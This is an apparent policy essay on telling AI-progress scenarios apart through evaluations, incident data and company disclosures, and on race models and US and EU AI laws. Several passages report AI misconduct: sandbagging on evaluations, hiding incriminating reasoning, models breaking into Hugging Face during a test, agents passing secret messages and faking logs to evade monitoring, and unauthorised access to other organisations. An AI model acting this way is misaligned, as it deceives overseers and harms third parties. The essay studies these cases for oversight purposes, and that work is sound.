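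Publishing the weights of an AI model resembles building the dam, because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, whereas a developer that waits six months can still publish. But preventing an action can also have irreversible consequences. Strict rules might bankrupt a small company or drive its researchers to another country, and a later change in the law won't necessarily bring them back. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that a company can likewise gain by waiting before it makes an investment it can't reverse. Option value therefore favours whichever policy is easier to change, and anyone who uses it to argue for light or strict rules needs to show that those rules are the easier ones to change.

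Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision. In the worked example, a government that has to start with light rules would gain 15.4 from being able to follow the signal. One that could start with either set of rules would gain only 8.4, because without the signal it would have chosen strict rules and already had some protection. An advocate of light rules who quotes the 15.4 is leaving out the option of starting with strict rules.

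### When rivals hear the warning too

Good's theorem applies to a single decision maker whose surroundings don't react to what it learns. When several people hear the same news, each must deal with the others' responses, and everyone may end up worse off.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed this with a simple market. People trade claims to future supplies of corn, which depend on something like the weather, but they can't grow more corn. Advance news of the weather changes the prices of the claims but not the total amount of corn. People who dislike risk might pay a forecaster to keep quiet until they have traded, because the news makes some of them richer and others poorer before they can protect themselves. For example, two farmers who each fear a flood can agree to share their harvests, but once they know whose field will flood, the other farmer no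 longer has a reason to agree.

Public news becomes useful when people in the model can change what they produce, because they can invest in what the coming weather will favour. A warning about AI can have both kinds of effect. For example, it helps defenders repair software but may also change what competing developers believe about who is ahead.

Public information carries another risk when people want to act alike as well as correctly. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found that better public information always helps such people if they have no useful information of their own, but may leave them worse off if they do. They can put too much weight on an announcement because they know everyone else has heard it. A famous but flawed AI evaluation might mislead many governments at once in this way.

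*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

Take two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, with a maximum capability of 2. The formulas in the paper give these results:

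- If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 0. Reducing safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway. The two effects cancel out, so there is no reason to cut corners.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent. A team that knows it is weak takes chances to catch up, and it sometimes wins.
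- If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42 percent. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead reduces its safety to 0.3 so that its rival can't overtake it, and the chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

The order of the last two results can reverse when teams are less hostile. If they mind a rival's victory half as much and the maximum capability is 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both know everything. Complete ignorance is still safest, but a real developer can hardly avoid learning its own abilities.

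Luck plays no part in this model, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and applied the model to states. They found that states compete less when public information shows they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety when it shows they are close. Compared with each state knowing only its own capability, public information is more dangerous when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory, and safer otherwise.

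Their historical examples include the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Accurate information at the start might have prevented some of this buildup. In contrast, the information revealed by the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition. It showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was close, which led President Eisenhower to give the country's own satellite project higher priority.

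These models assume that competitors calculate well, and people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. The result in the title fits the fear that a competitor will take more risks when it learns it is behind, but fits less well with the prediction that a competitor far behind will give up.

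*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem that disclosure rules create. In the paper, a laboratory that finds evidence its model is dangerous can publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead, because more advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival may then speed up its research, which makes an accident more likely. Laboratories with the biggest leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

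In Ding's numerical example, a warning about a real danger lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if a rival accelerates in response, the probability rises by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on average as long as the rival accelerates after less than 75 percent of them. If the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, the rival accelerates after about 11 percent of warnings, so publishing them reduces the risk. A modest reward for reporting reduces it further because more laboratories publish warnings. With a large enough reward, the rival accelerates after every warning, and warnings make an accident more likely.

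In the same calculation, a law that forced laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would raise the overall probability of an accident from 3.6 percent to 3.8 percent. The rival would always accelerate, because 70 percent of laboratories with such findings are ahead, and accelerating is worthwhile once the probability that the laboratory is ahead reaches 60 percent. If the law instead required confidential reports to defenders, the probability of an accident would fall to 3.2 percent, even if those reports prevented a third less harm than public ones.

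This calculation is a model and not evidence about real laboratories. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. But news of a rival's progress can affect what a developer does. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

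Ding's results support sending the most revealing capability findings to a government agency, as Winter and Bullock's reporting requirements would, and publishing findings that reveal less about who is ahead. But outside researchers can't check confidential reports, and confidentiality protects against a race only if the agency can keep the secret and get the information to the defenders who need it.

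## Whether evaluations, incident reports and disclosures can tell the scenarios apart

The worked example assumed a signal that gives a warning in 80 percent of fast worlds and 10 percent of slow ones. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for a real evaluation, incident database or company report. But people can roughly estimate a finding's likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly it favors one scenario over another.

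### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability in one scenario divided by its probability in another. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the finding are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose again that a government puts the probability of fast progress at 0.3.

- If a finding has a probability of 0.95 in the fast world and 0.90 in the slow one, its ratio is about 1.06. The government's belief in fast progress should rise to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90), or 0.31.
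- If a finding has a probability of 0.6 in the fast world and 0.1 in the slow one, its ratio is 6. The government's belief should rise to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.72.

A finding that was almost certain to turn up whichever scenario holds barely helps tell the scenarios apart, even if it makes headlines. It would take about 33 independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, to provide as much evidence as one with a ratio of 6. Findings about AI are rarely independent. For example, a model that does well on one coding benchmark usually does well on the next.

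A finding that everybody thought unlikely can be very informative. If it had a probability of 10 percent in the fast world and 1 percent in the slow one, the government should raise its probability for the fast world from 30 percent to 81 percent.

### What both sides expected anyway

At a workshop in July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two groups strongly disagreed, and found none. The joint essay that came out of this, published in Asterisk that November, instead lists what they all expected. In the essay, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper.

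| Shared forecast | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| By 2027 or 2028, AI might match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks of 2025, and even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles | Early on some benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3 |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Undecided |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Undecided |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Already looks wrong for mathematics |
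| At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | Undecided |

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

The success of the benchmark forecast gives neither side a reason to change its view, because both had already allowed for high scores. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also see a gap between scores and usefulness, but a smaller one, and treat a few benchmarks such as RE-Bench as important evidence about automated AI research.

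The forecast about science is more interesting because it seems to have failed. Both sides signed it, but the *AI 2027* group would probably have been less surprised, since they said they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI wouldn't arrive before 2029. So its failure favours them only slightly, because a computer can check a mathematical proof, and success with proofs may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

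### One side has changed its forecast

The *AI 2027* group has revised its forecasts several times, sometimes later and sometimes earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and 2030 by the time of the joint essay. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. By April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were moving their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo changed the date by which he expected AI to replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

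The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50 percent. The group named a METR report on Anthropic as the largest single reason for the change.

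Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their view, and by their own account nothing that happened to AI capabilities in 2026 should have changed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called it strange that people had become more sympathetic to their view after GPT-5 disappointed them. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough tests their view. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they still expect slow effects on the labour market. They note that the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about risk, accepts this part of their argument because economic growth is average and US unemployment is below five percent.

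This makes most capability evaluations nearly useless for testing their view. That is convenient for them, but they aren't avoiding tests, because they do say what evidence would count, such as AI that improves itself. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large real-world effects. Crossing one wouldn't refute them, but it would make their claim that other barriers slow everything down much harder to defend.

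The joint essay ended with a promise of metrics that would distinguish the two futures. When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast a year later, they listed six or seven methods, none of which was a metric both sides had agreed on.

### Capability evaluations

METR's time horizon is probably the most closely watched measurement of AI progress. METR gives a model a large set of mostly software tasks, records how long skilled people take on each one, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

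Such growth would be surprising in Plateau, so it is good evidence against that scenario. It does little to distinguish Big AI from Takeoff, since capabilities keep growing in both. A shorter doubling time might mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but companies could also have shortened it by spending more on training.

The paper's title also states that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved nearly all the tasks, and few of the remaining ones were long enough to be informative. Adding longer tasks is expensive. To have two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work.

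The trend in METR's time horizons has held up better than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

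A reliable trend in time horizons would be more informative if anyone knew what level it had to reach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

Most of the measured progress is also on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use automatic marking to train models. METR therefore added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed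 the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction, would distinguish the scenarios better than any other evaluations METR has described. AI has to be good at choosing research directions before it can run its own research. A model that suddenly designed excellent evaluations would be much more likely in Takeoff than in Plateau or Big AI. The difficulty, which Toner's workshop identified, is that AI may master this kind of work last.

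AI progress looks less dramatic in data from real use than in benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations in the style of METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. These gaps are a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. They are weaker evidence about whether research is accelerating, since AI can speed up a research team considerably by doing many short tasks.

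#### The British cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests in which AI models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had the network's security design reviewed and did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

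Even with those advantages, the result is impressive, and the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Scores went from zero to complete success between one generation of models and the next, so the test would have given no early warning.

Irregular, another evaluator, reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but it did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It evaded detection 52 percent of the time, barely more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent, and evasion matters in a network with active defenders. The two evaluators used different targets, so both may be right. But a government that had read only Irregular's assessment might have concluded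 that hardened networks were safe for now.

Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's abilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but only 39 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The perfect score mainly shows that evaluators need to replace the old version.

The British result counts against Plateau but provides little evidence about the other scenarios. It is much more useful for deciding how to protect networks.

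#### Models that do worse than they can

Evaluators can usually trust a model's success on a test more than its failure. A model might fail because the testers used poor prompts, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently than in ordinary use. It might also underperform deliberately. When testers instructed Astra to do this, it could do so undetected. OpenAI also found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

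Evaluators had been relying on that reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was probably not strategically underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist also raised METR's confidence. As models' reasoning reveals less about them, outside evaluators will have to depend more on what developers tell them.

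In the worked example, a test that detects 80 percent of fast worlds leaves a 9 percent chance of fast progress when it gives no warning. If underperformance cut the detection rate to 60 percent, that chance would be 16 percent, but an official who didn't know about the underperformance would still think it was 9 percent.

### Incident data

Incident reports are a poor guide to which scenario holds, for reasons that have little to do with how carefully people write them.

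Incident counts rise when more people use AI. If reports double in a year when use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third, but a database that doesn't record use can't show this. In Plateau, open models spread widely, so incidents could climb for years while the technology hardly improved. They would also climb in the fast scenarios. Because a rising count is about equally likely in Plateau and in the fast scenarios, it barely helps tell them apart.

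Incident reporting systems also count different things. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to report illegal content, while the EU's cover "serious incidents", so adding their counts together would be meaningless.

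The public databases rely on volunteers or the news. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and Wei and Heim say such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an accident. The companies and users who know those details have little reason to submit them. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and government agencies, by contrast, all feed information about pesticides into a large network, because the harm is so spread out that no single group sees most of it. The same is probably true of harm from AI.

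The OECD's automated monitor turns news coverage into data. In its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*, an AI system labelled the model's launch a "hazard" because the model could plausibly cause harm, while noting that nobody had reported any. The label is defensible, but a researcher who counted such entries would partly be measuring how many articles journalists had written about new models.

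The greatest weakness, which Casper and colleagues described, is the lack of information about unprecedented events. Suppose the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent if progress is fast and 0.1 percent if it is slow. A government that thinks fast progress is 30 percent likely should then lower that estimate only to 29.6 percent after a year without a catastrophe. Officials may find a quiet year much more reassuring than such a small change justifies.

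A single incident can be more informative than the total number of incidents. Before July 2026, an AI breaking into another company during a test would have seemed more likely to people who expected fast progress than to people who didn't. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considered METR's report on Anthropic much bigger news than the attack on Hugging Face.

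Incident data are better suited to showing whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, a question that Kapoor and Narayanan raise in their Knight essay. The danger from misuse depends on the answer. The essay's case for slow economic change rests on how long organisations take to adopt technology, but a criminal can use AI without waiting for an organisation to change. A good record of attacks, including failed ones, would help answer the question whichever scenario holds.

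### What companies disclose

Takeoff would begin inside an AI company, with models the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make it untenable to claim that the company's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Someone looking only at the released models could still argue this. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress from about 1.7 times its earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

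The higher estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

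- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.
- On Anthropic's own capability index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4.
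- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain.

This is the public finding that best distinguishes the scenarios so far. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. That figure alone can't tell the scenarios apart, because the comparison also depends on how likely the finding would have been in a slow world. Narayanan and Kapoor never gave a figure for that, though they thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement. If the probabilities were 4 percent in a fast world and 0.5 percent in a slow one, a government that had put the chance of fast progress at 30 percent should raise it to 77 percent.

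The true likelihood ratio is probably lower, because METR's estimate is so uncertain and a speed-up of 1.1 times would be unsurprising in a slow world. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern in a race, but anyone who updates on the report is therefore largely trusting METR.

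The episode also allows a rare comparison of what a company published with what it knew. In August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

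This small difference in wording mattered because, as Cotra explains, the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

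Someone who read only the public report in August would have learned that research was speeding up, which is valuable, but not that the company was unsure whether it had crossed its own threshold.

### Indicators of automated AI research

The obvious indicators measure how much AI helps individual employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

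These figures are weaker evidence of which scenario holds than a doubling of overall progress would be, even though they sound more dramatic. In the joint essay, both groups expected that when AI automated part of the research process, bottlenecks elsewhere would limit the overall speedup to a modest one. Big productivity gains are therefore likely in both of their scenarios, so the evidence that would distinguish them is a dramatic increase in the overall pace.

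Cotra works through how the two quantities are related:

1. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how good the algorithms are. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour.
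3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the labour increase must be about tenfold.

The tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff, which is encouraging. But the tenfold estimate depends on simple assumptions, and the staff were judging their own productivity, which they may exaggerate.

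Random assignment avoids that last problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they spent eight hours making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. Repeating it with every major model would give METR a measure of progress that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

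In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead proposed measuring AI progress by coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. They also proposed using AI companies' revenue, which is easier to check but depends on what customers will buy and would miss progress that companies kept to themselves. Anthropic has published a graph of how many of its research tasks AI performs at each level of automation. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated it and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

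Officials would learn most from estimates of overall AI progress, including unreleased models, and of how much of any acceleration AI has caused. Only the companies have the data for these estimates. Regular reports would also be much more useful than a single one, because Takeoff requires the gains to compound, whereas the pace could double once in Big AI if research then ran into some other limit.

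### What separates which scenarios, and how early

The lead times below are rough judgments. They run from the moment when outsiders could know about the observation.

| Observation | What it helps to separate | Likely lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons keep doubling quickly | Plateau from the other four | A year or more |
| Progress inside a company speeds up because of AI, and the speed-up grows | Takeoff from Plateau and Big AI | Months, perhaps a year or two |
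| AI does well on research tasks that need judgment | Takeoff from Big AI | Probably short |
| A few firms take most of the revenue and customers | Big AI from Plateau | Years |
| Employment and economic growth depart from their usual range | Gradual change from rapid change | Little or none in Takeoff |
| The number of reported incidents rises | Almost nothing | None |
| Governments share information or restrict one another's access to AI | Diplomacy from Arms Race | Varies |

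Evaluations, incident reports and disclosures are not much help with the last row. Arms Race and Diplomacy differ in what governments do, which diplomats are better placed to observe than evaluators are.

The forecasts that followed METR's report suggest that Takeoff might come with little warning. When Lifland and colleagues conditioned their main model on METR's finding, it gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, three months after they published. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates as late as mid-2028. Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. These forecasts could easily be too early, as some of the group's earlier ones were, but a government that wanted to use the warning would have to plan for timelines about this short.

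Outside evaluations also took up some of the available time. METR published its assessment only a week after its staff finished at Anthropic, but the acceleration it described had begun about a year earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by more than 60 percent during an eleven-week study. OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra roughly four weeks before the model's release, and the British institute published its result almost three months after the release.

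## Whether governments can act on what they are told

A government that read METR's finding about Anthropic as a sign of Takeoff would have had perhaps a few months to respond. Whether it could respond depends on three legal powers that people often confuse: the power to demand information from a company, to punish a company that withholds it or lies, and to restrict an AI system because of what the information shows. Only the third lets the government act on the system itself. The threat of a fine makes a company more likely to report a dangerous model, but once the company has reported on time, the fine doesn't affect what it does next.

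### Four laws and three powers

The table covers three American state laws and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Law | Demand information | Punish failure to give it | Restrict a model because of what it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published framework and transparency reports; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
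| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly independent audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Documents on request; access to the model for testing; reports of serious incidents | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

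The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The fine also applies to a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a safety promise in that document is enforceable in court. But the developer can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't let officials delay or shut down a model, whatever a report contains, so by itself it leaves q, the lever's chance of success in the worked example, at zero.

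The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, prohibited a developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum fines as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the act's obligations were broad and not specific enough, so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The resulting amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law, which has no such prohibition on deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) called the new $1 million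 fine modest.

New York did keep some of its own additions. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act. Large developers must also file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This requirement makes a release conditional on filing ownership and contact details, not on the results of safety tests.

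Illinois has gone furthest of the three states in checking what companies report. From 2028, independent auditors will check every year whether each large developer follows its own safety protocols, so a company with weak protocols could pass easily. The law gives the state no authority to decide which models are acceptable. Akerman, a law firm, compares it to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves investors to judge them.

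The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws with all three powers, and Articles 91 to 93 connect them in sequence. The European Commission can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can run its own tests on the model and require access to it, including its source code. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces the same fines as one that withholds documents.

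The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a company uses only to automate its own research. Takeoff would begin with that kind of use. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but the state can only read the risk summaries it receives and pass them on.

### The first year of reporting in California

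The public can't yet know how many incident reports California received in 2026, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary from Cal OES isn't due until 2027. That summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

The best-known AI incident of the year did not have to be in it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, the law's 15-day deadline never applied, because the law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

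- someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

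Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not catastrophic. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the exclusion for evaluations as another reason.

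That second reason is debatable. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. This looks a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring, although the state would also have to conclude that it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An official who had read that report before the hearing might have given a different answer.

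People learned about the break-in without the reporting law. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI also chose to let METR and Redwood investigate, on terms it set. They examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

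SB 53's procedure for keeping itself up to date doesn't address this problem. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of an incident. Other states have copied that definition. The text reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* has the same injury threshold and the same exclusion for evaluations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois closely follows California's definitions. A 72-hour reporting deadline is better than a 15-day one, but only for incidents that the definition covers.

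Enforcement of SB 53 has been hard to find. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

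The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made more progress with older laws. In August he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for being a public nuisance, seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order against the practices (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

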